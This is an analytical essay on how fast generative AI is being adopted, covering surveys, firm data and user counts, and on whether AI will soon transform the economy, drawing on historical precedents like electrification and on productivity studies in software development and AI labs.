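In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of respondents who use generative AI for any purpose has risen every quarter, from 44.6 percent in August 2024 to 61.8 percent in May 2026, an average of about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. The share who use it for work dipped from 33.3 to 31.0 percent in late 2024 and then rose to 45.2 percent. Neither series shows signs of levelling off, but growth this early is weak evidence of how high adoption will eventually go.

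### Why the surveys of people disagree

In February 2026 the two surveys of individuals differed by nine points. Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots, while Bick and colleagues found that 57.9 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI. The difference in age range alone could explain the gap. People over 64 make up a little over a fifth of American adults, so if about 18 percent of them used chatbots and 57.9 percent of younger adults did, the overall figure would be 49 percent. The 18 percent figure is plausible, because only 28 percent of people aged 50 and over told Pew they used ChatGPT. The questions also differ, since generative AI includes tools inside office software that some people wouldn't call chatbots.

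Age can't explain the difference in reported daily use. About half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey said they used one daily. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week but a quarter use it every day, or about 15 percent of working-age adults. Pew's respondents described their usual habits, with answers such as "about once a day", while the Real-Time Population Survey covers use in the previous week. People may well remember their habits as more regular than they are. A forecast of daily use should specify which survey will be used to judge it, because the choice could change the result by nine percentage points.

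Summaries of surveys can also change what was measured. Illingworth writes that about half of American adults have never used a chatbot, but Pew reported that 51 percent *do not* use one, a group that may include people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave up. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether non-users have yet to try the product or tried it and didn't like it.

Surveys disagree on whether generative AI use at work is rising or falling, so a forecaster who saw only one of them would be overconfident. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Gallup and Bick's team both report continued growth towards 50 percent of workers, while Hartley and colleagues report a decrease.

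### Why 18 percent of firms can employ 78 percent of workers

Allen attributes most of the gap between the two firm figures to how each survey counts firms. The Census Bureau counts each firm equally, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Atlanta survey weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

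A hypothetical town has 99 firms of 10 people and one firm of 1,000. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, only 18 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 59 percent of the town's workers. Many of those workers may never use AI themselves. Allen therefore treats the 78 percent as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI tools. The same executives reported that 54 percent of the labour force worked at firms using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. That is much closer to the 41 percent of workers who said in the same month that they used generative AI for their jobs.

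The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025. It had previously asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and in September about 10 percent did. It now asks about use in any business function, and by December the figure was 18 percent. A chart that joined the two series would seem to show adoption nearly doubling in three months, much as Google+ seemed to lose 50 million users when Google changed how it defined them.

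AI use within firms is often limited. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that, in a May survey of businesses in the bank's region, 34 percent said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, 25 percent were only testing it and 11 percent didn't use it at all. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI. But for each individual task surveyed, such as analysing data, at most 70 percent of the workers who do it use AI for it.

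Shallow use could deepen, since the same researchers found that people who had used generative AI for longer used it for more tasks. This fits the idea that learning to use it takes an initial effort that need not be repeated for each new task. But in surveys between May and July 2026, reported by Stanford Digital Economy Lab, executives at firms in most of the seven countries covered forecast less use of generative AI in three years' time. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth in use that workers report, and managers' forecasts of new technology have often been wrong, some too high and others too low.

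Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* was more optimistic in 2025. It fitted an S-curve to data from Ramp, a corporate card company. Nearly 40 percent of businesses in the data paid for AI, and the curve reached about 80 percent by 2028. Epoch called the fit naive, which is fair for a curve drawn so early, and warned that Ramp's customers may be early adopters.

### OpenAI's counts and the banks' counts

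Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's user numbers, but the company has published them often enough to show a trend. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025, over 1 billion at the end of August 2026 and 1.2 billion that autumn, or about 15 percent of the world's population.

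ChatGPT's growth has been uneven. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that ChatGPT was once again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. It had 900 million weekly users that month and just over 1 billion in August, when growth of 10 percent a month would have brought it to about 1.6 billion.

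The payment figures are harder to reconcile. PNC found that about 2 percent of households paid for a generative AI subscription, and Bank of America found about 3 percent in March 2026. Illingworth stresses that each bank looked only at its own customers. In the same winter, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* claimed more than 50 million consumer subscribers worldwide. According to Epoch AI, about 16 percent of visits to ChatGPT's website in 2025 came from the United States. If 16 percent of subscribers were also American, there would be 8 million of them, enough for 6 percent of American households to have one each.

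This estimate is rough, because subscribers may live in different places from visitors. The banks' figures could also be too low if they miss app-store subscriptions. A range of 2 to 6 percent seems safer than either number alone, and even 6 percent is low.

Household data also omit companies that buy AI for their staff. OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers in November and had revenue of $17 billion last quarter, according to Mediasat. That is about $425 per customer, compared with $60 a quarter from a $20 monthly subscription. Much of Anthropic's revenue must therefore come from customers who spend far more than a typical household, presumably businesses.

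### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Claims that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies often rely on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In October 1984 the US government's labour survey began asking workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" It also asked about computers at home. Bick and colleagues modelled their questions about generative AI on these, and surveyed 5,014 people in August 2024 and 5,329 in November.

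The respondents came from an online panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of Americans. The researchers set targets for age, income, education and other traits, dropped people who answered too fast, and weighted the rest to match the government survey. They also put the questions to a different online panel and got very similar results. Traits that nobody measured, such as a liking for new gadgets, could still skew the results.

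The comparison counts years from each technology's first mass-market product, taken to be the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for generative AI. The first computer survey therefore came three years after launch, and the AI surveys about two. Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the corresponding figures for overall use.

| Technology | Years since launch | Used for work | Used overall |
|---|---|---|---|
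| Personal computer | 3 | 25% | 20% |
| Internet | 2 | No separate figure | 20% |
| Generative AI, first estimates | 2 | 27% | 39% |

Bick and colleagues concluded that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC did, and overall faster than either the PC or the internet.

In October 2025, Bick and colleagues revised their estimate of overall generative AI use in late 2024 from 39 to 45 percent, and their estimate of weekly use at work from 23 to 27 percent. The six-point change in overall use is larger than any quarterly rise in their series. They still described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives the same two percentages but calls adoption at work faster than the PC's. Their quarterly series supports that wording, since it now shows 31 to 33 percent of workers using generative AI in late 2024, compared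 with 25 percent using computers in 1984.

### Does the comparison hold up?

The choice of launch dates affects the size of generative AI's lead over the personal computer but doesn't reverse it. Personal computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers if counted from 1977, when Apple began selling the Apple II. Epoch AI considered counting generative AI from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released to developers in 2020, which would add about two years. Generative AI is ahead whether both technologies are counted from their early versions or from their mass-market ones. They are roughly level only if AI is counted from its early version and the PC from its mass-market one. The internet is harder to date because universities were using it long before households could.

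The 1984 question probably led to an overestimate of PC adoption because it asked about "a computer", which would include terminals connected to office mainframes that employers had installed well before 1981.

How often people use a technology matters more than whether they use it at all. In late 2024 about 10 percent of workers used generative AI every workday, and by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 12 percent did. The 1984 yes-or-no question didn't record how often people used their computers, but few employers would have bought a computer for someone who rarely used it. If most of the 25 percent who said yes used theirs daily, then daily use at work was about twice as common for the PC after three years as it was for generative AI.

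The usual objection to comparing generative AI's adoption with that of PCs and the internet is cost. The Decoder pointed out that the older technologies cost more and needed more infrastructure, which makes direct comparisons difficult, and Bick and colleagues had earlier said much the same. A family had to buy a computer, and to go online it also needed a modem and an internet subscription. ChatGPT ran on devices people already had, and they could use it for free. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) attribute AI's fast adoption to its usefulness as well as to existing infrastructure and ease of use. They work for Anthropic, which sells a chatbot. The speed of adoption alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

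Adoption is still fast, and someone forecasting how many people will use a free chatbot next year should expect fast growth, whatever the reason for it. But the objection makes fast adoption weaker evidence of the technology's value, because trying a chatbot takes only a few minutes, whereas a family that bought a PC in 1983 spent a lot of money on it.

Other free online services might be a fairer reference class for generative AI's first months. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and Epoch AI found only two services that had probably got there faster, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Google+ also gained users very quickly but later failed, so fast early growth doesn't guarantee lasting adoption.

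Epoch also compared ChatGPT with the trend in household technologies since electricity. On that trend, a technology would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch estimates that weekly use of ChatGPT passed 10 percent in just under two years and 30 percent about six months later. The trend includes only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of households, a bias that Epoch acknowledges. The 30 percent estimate also looks too high, because only 34 percent of adults in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey reported using ChatGPT at all. Still, even 15 percent would have been well ahead of the trend.

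### The claim that AI is being pushed on people

Some writers argue that figures like these overstate how much people want AI. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* (2026), a newsletter, says that many workers are under a lot of pressure to use AI and do so without real conviction. Its writer asks why people aren't using it more actively if it is so transformative. Illingworth, who is mainly concerned with social pressure, thinks most people who don't use chatbots have considered using them and decided against it. He advises readers to learn about AI but "refuse the urgency that comes bundled with it".

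Smartphones also needed a heavy push, so pressure alone doesn't show that a product lacks value. But these writers also claim that much of the current use isn't voluntary, and the data can partly test that.

Bundling is the best evidence that people can use generative AI without seeking it out. Google and other search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 60 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center they read them. Since only 49 percent use chatbots, at least 11 percent of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had read one. Most users of Google's summaries had only searched for something. In August 2025, the summaries had 2 billion monthly users, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to StartupCafe's *ChatGPT se apropie de 700 milioane utilizatori activi săptămânal*.

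OpenAI now also bundles personal agents, called dots, with ChatGPT Enterprise. The agents, introduced in September 2026, run continuously and can act without being asked. Mediasat reports that they are on by default for companies with a subscription, so a future count of companies that have dots will include some whose staff have never used one.

There is much less evidence on employer mandates. The Real-Time Population Survey includes the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and employees who use it only because a manager insists will also answer yes. According to the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a firm's climate and policies play an important role in who adopts, but encouragement and compulsion could both produce that result. Allen adds that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would inflate adoption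 estimates from surveys of executives. To distinguish voluntary from compulsory use, researchers would have to ask workers whether they would stop using AI if their employer let them.

Few households pay for generative AI, and many people view AI negatively. In Pew's survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16 percent expected a positive one, and 63 percent thought it was advancing too quickly. Illingworth reports that 83 percent of non-users gave lack of interest as a reason for not using it, and 60 percent called it a major reason. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

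### Evidence that people choose it

Bundling does not easily explain why some chatbots are used more than others. In Pew's survey, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Google's Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI. If bundling were the main cause of chatbot use, Google, Microsoft and Meta should be ahead, because they could all place their assistants inside products that people already opened every day. OpenAI had no such product when it released ChatGPT, yet it gained a million users in five days. Some people may use Copilot or Meta AI without knowing the name, but that would have to be very common to reverse a lead of 20 points or more.

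Pressure from employers can't explain use at home either. In November 2025, about 50 percent of working-age adults used generative AI outside work, up 10 percentage points in a year, while 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs. Employers may influence home use indirectly without compelling it, because people who learn to use AI at work seem more likely to use it elsewhere.

Early surveys of generative AI in workplaces found a good deal of use without managers' knowledge or approval, which shows that some demand came before any mandate. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, on an earlier example, in which employees frustrated with their firms' software signed up for Box on their own and then brought it into the company. Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the gap between surveys of generative AI, now that executives themselves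 report high rates of use.

Use has also become more frequent. The share of workers using generative AI daily rose from about 9 to 12 percent in the year to November 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, though OpenAI is describing its own product. Nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week, so they seem unlike the people who created Google+ profiles and forgot them. But that percentage overstates how many people keep using generative AI, because those who quit no longer call themselves users. A better test would be to measure how many of each month's new users continue to use it.

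Negative opinions don't seem to stop people from using AI. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect it to harm society, at 48 percent, although Pew found that younger people used AI more. Many people may think AI is bad for society but useful to them. About 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said they hurt it. Since only 49 percent use chatbots, roughly six in ten users think chatbots help their productivity.

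The low share of users who pay is the most ambiguous evidence. Illingworth concedes that people may not pay because the free version is good enough, and it keeps getting better. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limits on ordinary text conversations for free accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, and people who never reach a limit have little reason to pay.

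Payment is also growing faster than use. By Epoch's figures, 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users (4 percent) paid in April 2025, compared with more than 100 million of 1.2 billion (about 8 percent) in December 2026. Part of the rise may come from counting business accounts differently. At PNC, the share of households paying rose by about 155 percent in a year, so at least three in five of the paying households had probably started within that year. The average subscription lasted seven months, but if that average includes subscriptions that are still running, it is low partly because many people had only just signed up.

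### Separating chosen AI from AI that arrives

The claim about pushing is therefore largely right about search summaries but largely wrong about ChatGPT. Workplace use falls somewhere in between, and current surveys can't show where. Forecasters should count these uses separately, because a total for "AI users" can combine people who write to a chatbot every evening with people who glanced at a summary during a web search.

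Forecasters can treat AI built into another product like any other bundled feature. If Google shows AI summaries for more searches, the number of "AI users" will rise even if nobody wants AI more than before. Forecasters learn more from how many people ask a follow-up question after reading a summary, or would turn summaries on if they were off by default.

Gemini fits neither group neatly, because people can open its app deliberately or come across it in Google's other products. Google claims a billion monthly users for the app, and Meta claimed over a billion for its assistant in 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns that neither figure is directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly total. A monthly count includes anyone who used the product at least once that month, so it will be higher than a weekly count for the same product.

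### Generative AI among the earlier cases

| Measure | Generative AI | Earlier products | Where generative AI stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 49% of US adults after a little over three years | Smartphones: 35% of US adults four years after the iPhone | Ahead, but trying a chatbot is much easier than buying a phone |
| Regular use by choice | Over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | Google+: 300 million monthly "in-stream" users, loosely counted | Far past Google+ |
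| Daily use at work | 12% of US workers after three years | Computers: 25% of workers in 1984, frequency unknown | Probably behind |
| Household payment | About 2 to 3% of US households | Prodigy: about 1% of US households; Prestel: under 0.5% of British ones | Past videotex, far behind smartphones |
| Use after support ends | No test yet | Smartphones kept their users when carrier subsidies ended | Unknown |

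Generative AI has already spread further than the failures in this table and the Picturephone, even when counting only people who pay for it, the measure on which it looks weakest. A forecaster who still uses those products as the closest comparisons would need to explain why people who use generative AI every week will stop.

Measured by the share of households that pay for it, generative AI resembles a successful product at an early stage. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, that share is slightly above 1.7 percent, the average level at which the post-war products studied by Golder and Tellis took off. The number of paying households has also more than doubled in a year. The comparison is imperfect because households can cancel a subscription at the end of the month, whereas buying a product such as a microwave oven can't be undone once it is old.

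OpenAI's free accounts are a form of promotion, much as free Minitel terminals were in France. If the company ever restricts them sharply, the number of people who then pay or move to another free chatbot will be better evidence of demand than the current number of weekly users. A forecaster could start by asking current users what they would do without the free version, then discount their answers, as with any survey of intentions.

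## Judging claims about the pace of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. User counts are poor evidence of it, because nearly everyone could use generative AI without the economy changing much. The counts don't measure how much work people do with AI.

An essay on the pace of AI, *Lab vs. Life*, quotes an estimate of the amount. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI makes the hours in which people use it about 25 percent more productive:

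productivity gain = share of work hours with AI × gain in those hours

0.875% = 3.5% × 25%.

If the share of hours spent using AI rose tenfold, to 35 percent, the gain would still be under 9 percent. That would be a lot for one technology, but the industrial revolution eventually multiplied output per person many times. Anyone who forecasts transformation has to assume that AI will add far more to each hour of use or take over work without a person using it.

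### The case for decades

The best-known argument for a slow transformation is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. (A different Kapoor studied lithography machines with Adner.) Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic effects to take decades even if AI systems keep improving quickly.

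The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economy into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Diffusion, as the essay uses the term, covers more than the spread of adoption. It begins with early adopters, such as individuals who make simple apps with AI, an example Narayanan gives in slides on the essay. It ends with adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

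Each stage has its own delays. An invention may do well on tests that leave out most of a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorising law, which language models are good at, and largely omits the skills lawyers use with clients. Turning an invention into a dependable product often requires trials in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their makers had to learn from actual roads. Much of what an AI system would need to know about a workplace is also a trade secret or has never been written down.

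Adoption can be slow even when access is immediate. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, on any given day almost a year after their release. The guide also reports that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. This is evidence against a long delay, because users had been slow to change a setting and OpenAI removed that obstacle by automating the choice.

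A software update cannot easily change organisations or laws. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. In medicine, a tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and such failures make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so the remaining delays tend to be in other parts of the work. In law, both sides may use AI to write longer arguments, which benefits no one else.

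For a forecaster, the weak point of this case is that it has no deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045 and say that their thesis is "almost tautological" in many readers' minds. Nobody could score the thesis as it stands, because "decades" could mean twenty years or sixty. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their work, nevertheless concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

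### Factory electrification

The main precedent for a long delay is the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had not yet raised productivity and compared them with electric motors.

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft that ran through the building. Belts connected the shaft to every machine, so the machines all turned whenever the shaft did. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the shaft, and arranged them by how much power they needed.

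The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. At first many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, or with several motors that each drove a group of machines, and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

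In 1899 electric motors supplied slightly under 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. Part of the delay was financial, because owners had little reason to tear down working factories built around steam engines before they wore out.

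The length of this delay depends on the starting date, as it does for consumer products. It was about forty years from the first power stations, but only about twenty from when motors supplied 5 percent of factory power. Generative AI is probably past the equivalent of the first power station. It has also passed the 5 percent level as a share of workers, but may not have as a share of work hours.

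Later technologies seem to have raised productivity sooner. Computers still took time, and in the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) reports that people often attribute this delay to the time firms took to change their processes and organisation. But an article from the IMF (2025) describes the productivity gains from computing as historically unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effects of steam. If societies are getting better at using new technologies, forty years is too long an estimate for AI, though steam, electricity and computing are only three cases from which to infer a trend.

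### Why AI could be faster

*Lab vs. Life* suggests that people who expect fast change could reply that AI, unlike the electric motor, might redesign the workplace around itself. AI can already write the software that connects it to a company's other systems and explain to new users how to use it. A sufficiently capable system could learn a job from the documents and messages that a new employee would read, so the firm would not have to rearrange the job to suit the system. The paper adds that slow firms may not set the pace, because a start-up without old procedures, or a country with few rules, could adopt AI first and take business from everyone else, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

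Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology. However capable a system is, other people still decide whether to license it for medical use and who pays for its mistakes. Liability, regulation and customers' distrust would also restrain the reckless start-up. This argument is convincing for hospitals and aircraft, but much less so for advertising, translation or software, where a firm can usually try something new without permission.

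The next reply is that AI spreads over existing infrastructure, so an office can start using a new model on the day of its release. *AI is not normal technology* therefore argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, because they took off in years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they argue that access was only one of many steps, and that AI's spread feels faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it. Some of the infrastructure is also unfinished, since AI companies are still building data centres and facing public anger over them.

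The possibility that AI will speed up AI research affects the argument more than either reply does. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI needs only a few thousand adopters, all of them its own employees. If each system helped to build a better one more quickly, AI could become far more capable while most firms were still learning to use the previous version. The number of people who like chatbots would then have little to do with when transformative AI arrives.

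Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such self-improvement to produce a sudden transformation, because a better design doesn't remove the external obstacles to building and using AI. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself in this way. That is a large concession, because the obstacles they describe include the shortage of human time for adapting products to each workplace, which very capable AI could relieve.

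### A company that told its developers to double their output

Programmers adopted generative AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so software development provides the best evidence so far on how AI use affects output. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, and merging adds them to the product, normally after a colleague has reviewed them.

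*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company had reached its target in the tenth month.

AI may not have caused all of that rise, because other changes at the company could have affected everyone at once. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. In their main estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer started and grew with experience, while the order itself had little immediate effect. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and his colleagues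 think those methods miss part of an effect that grows over time. That is plausible, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

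In a sense, AI removed an obstacle to its own use, as people who expect fast change predict. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues had no data on defects that customers found or on how hard the code will be to maintain. If the unread code turns out to be poor, the company will have only postponed the obstacle.

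Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. Companies with a lot of old code may have to wait until rebuilding it is worth the cost, as owners of steam-driven factories did during electrification.

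He and colleagues treat this company's gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and already favoured them. Its monthly spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, to agents that carry out whole tasks unattended.

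| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all the tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product, from a very large increase in lines of code to a 30 percent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased overall since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study did not cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

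The explanation they favour is that people still do some of the steps, and that extra code is a poor substitute for the missing human work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and rises as they become interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. In a standard production function the exponent is (σ − 1)/σ, which here is −3. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen only for illustration, output is

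*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the code that AI helps to write and *H* is the human work of checking and releasing it. Both start at 1, so *Y* does too.

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output *Y* rises by 21 percent. If *A* grows tenfold, *Y* rises by 26 percent, which is the most that increasing *A* alone can add. But if *H* doubles along with *A*, *Y* doubles too. Forecasts of slow and fast transformation can use the same equation and differ only on whether AI will soon be able to supply *H*.

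Other measurements support the same conclusion. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the Python functions (small units of a program) that American developers published. The abstract published with their data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the resulting increase in code contributions at 3.6 percent. The tools have improved since then, so the current effect is probably larger.

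Outside software, the consultancy McKinsey (August 2026) reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit from AI stayed at 37 percent. Profit is an imperfect measure of output, however, because competing firms that all become more efficient may cut their prices, which passes most of the benefit to their customers.

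### AI in the laboratories that build it

If AI speeds up AI research, the effect should appear first at the companies that develop AI. Anthropic (June 2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although people still supervised that work.

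Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent, so outside evidence is useful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study, 17 percent of pull requests contained traceable signs that AI had written code. Anthropic's 80 percent could still be right, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, the study probably excludes the laboratories' private code, and Anthropic may be well ahead of the average. But the study is a reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry.

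Even an accurate share of AI-written code reveals little about speed. AI wrote about 90 percent of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, and the estimated gain in output was about one and a half times, not tenfold. The share of research that AI leads is a better measure, though it has limits too. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old pace, one task after another, research goes

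1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. At 26 percent, that is at most 1.35 times. At 50 percent it would be 2 times, and at 90 percent 10 times.

Even a generous reading of Anthropic's figure implies only a modest acceleration under this formula, which is a reason for caution about the present. But some forecasters worry about the next few years because the share rose from almost nothing to 26 percent in six months, and each further point adds more speed than the one before. Progress may still not accelerate sharply, since the remaining work could be the hardest to hand over, and experiments need computer chips and time however quickly an AI system can design them.

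### Altman's statement

In August 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong about a few things. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines." According to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), he explained that people keep buying from the same companies and want to keep using their tools in the same way. He thought this was mostly good because it would make the transition smoother.

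Altman's statement that change is late is more credible than a boast, because a company that raises money on expectations of rapid change has little to gain from saying so. The statement is weaker evidence about the cause, because he blames inertia, which attributes the delay to customers rather than to his products. TechSpot calls the explanation debatable, and unreliable products or low trust in AI companies could cause the same delay. Altman gave no date for the old timeline or the new one, so readers can expect slower change but can't tell how much slower.

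His statement is about the wider economy, not what AI systems will be able to do. AI could improve faster than he expected and still change offices more slowly.

### Auditing the claim of fast transformation

"ChatGPT gained users faster than any earlier product, so the economy will be transformed within a few years."

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI "the fastest-diffusing technology in human history", but Threads and Pokémon Go probably grew faster at first than ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the usual chart of ChatGPT's first two months because it compares the chatbot with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They also point out that ChatGPT seemed to need another year to go from 100 to 200 million users. That slowdown didn't last. It is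 fair to say that people adopted AI quickly, but not that they adopted it faster than any earlier product.

The claim fails because it defines adoption as people using a chatbot, then draws a conclusion about the output of the economy. User counts, however large, can't support that conclusion without evidence about how many hours people use chatbots and what they produce in that time. That evidence is best in software, where a large rise in coding has led to a small rise in releases.

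The remaining steps don't strengthen the claim. Because it is about the economy, it should be compared with steam, electricity and computing rather than popular apps, and all three took much longer than a few years to raise productivity. The ceiling on users is not in dispute, but the claim includes no estimate of when the complements, such as new procedures and enough people to check AI's work, will be ready. Past forecasts also count against it, because Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its predictions about AI systems eerily accurate, but say he has conceded that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

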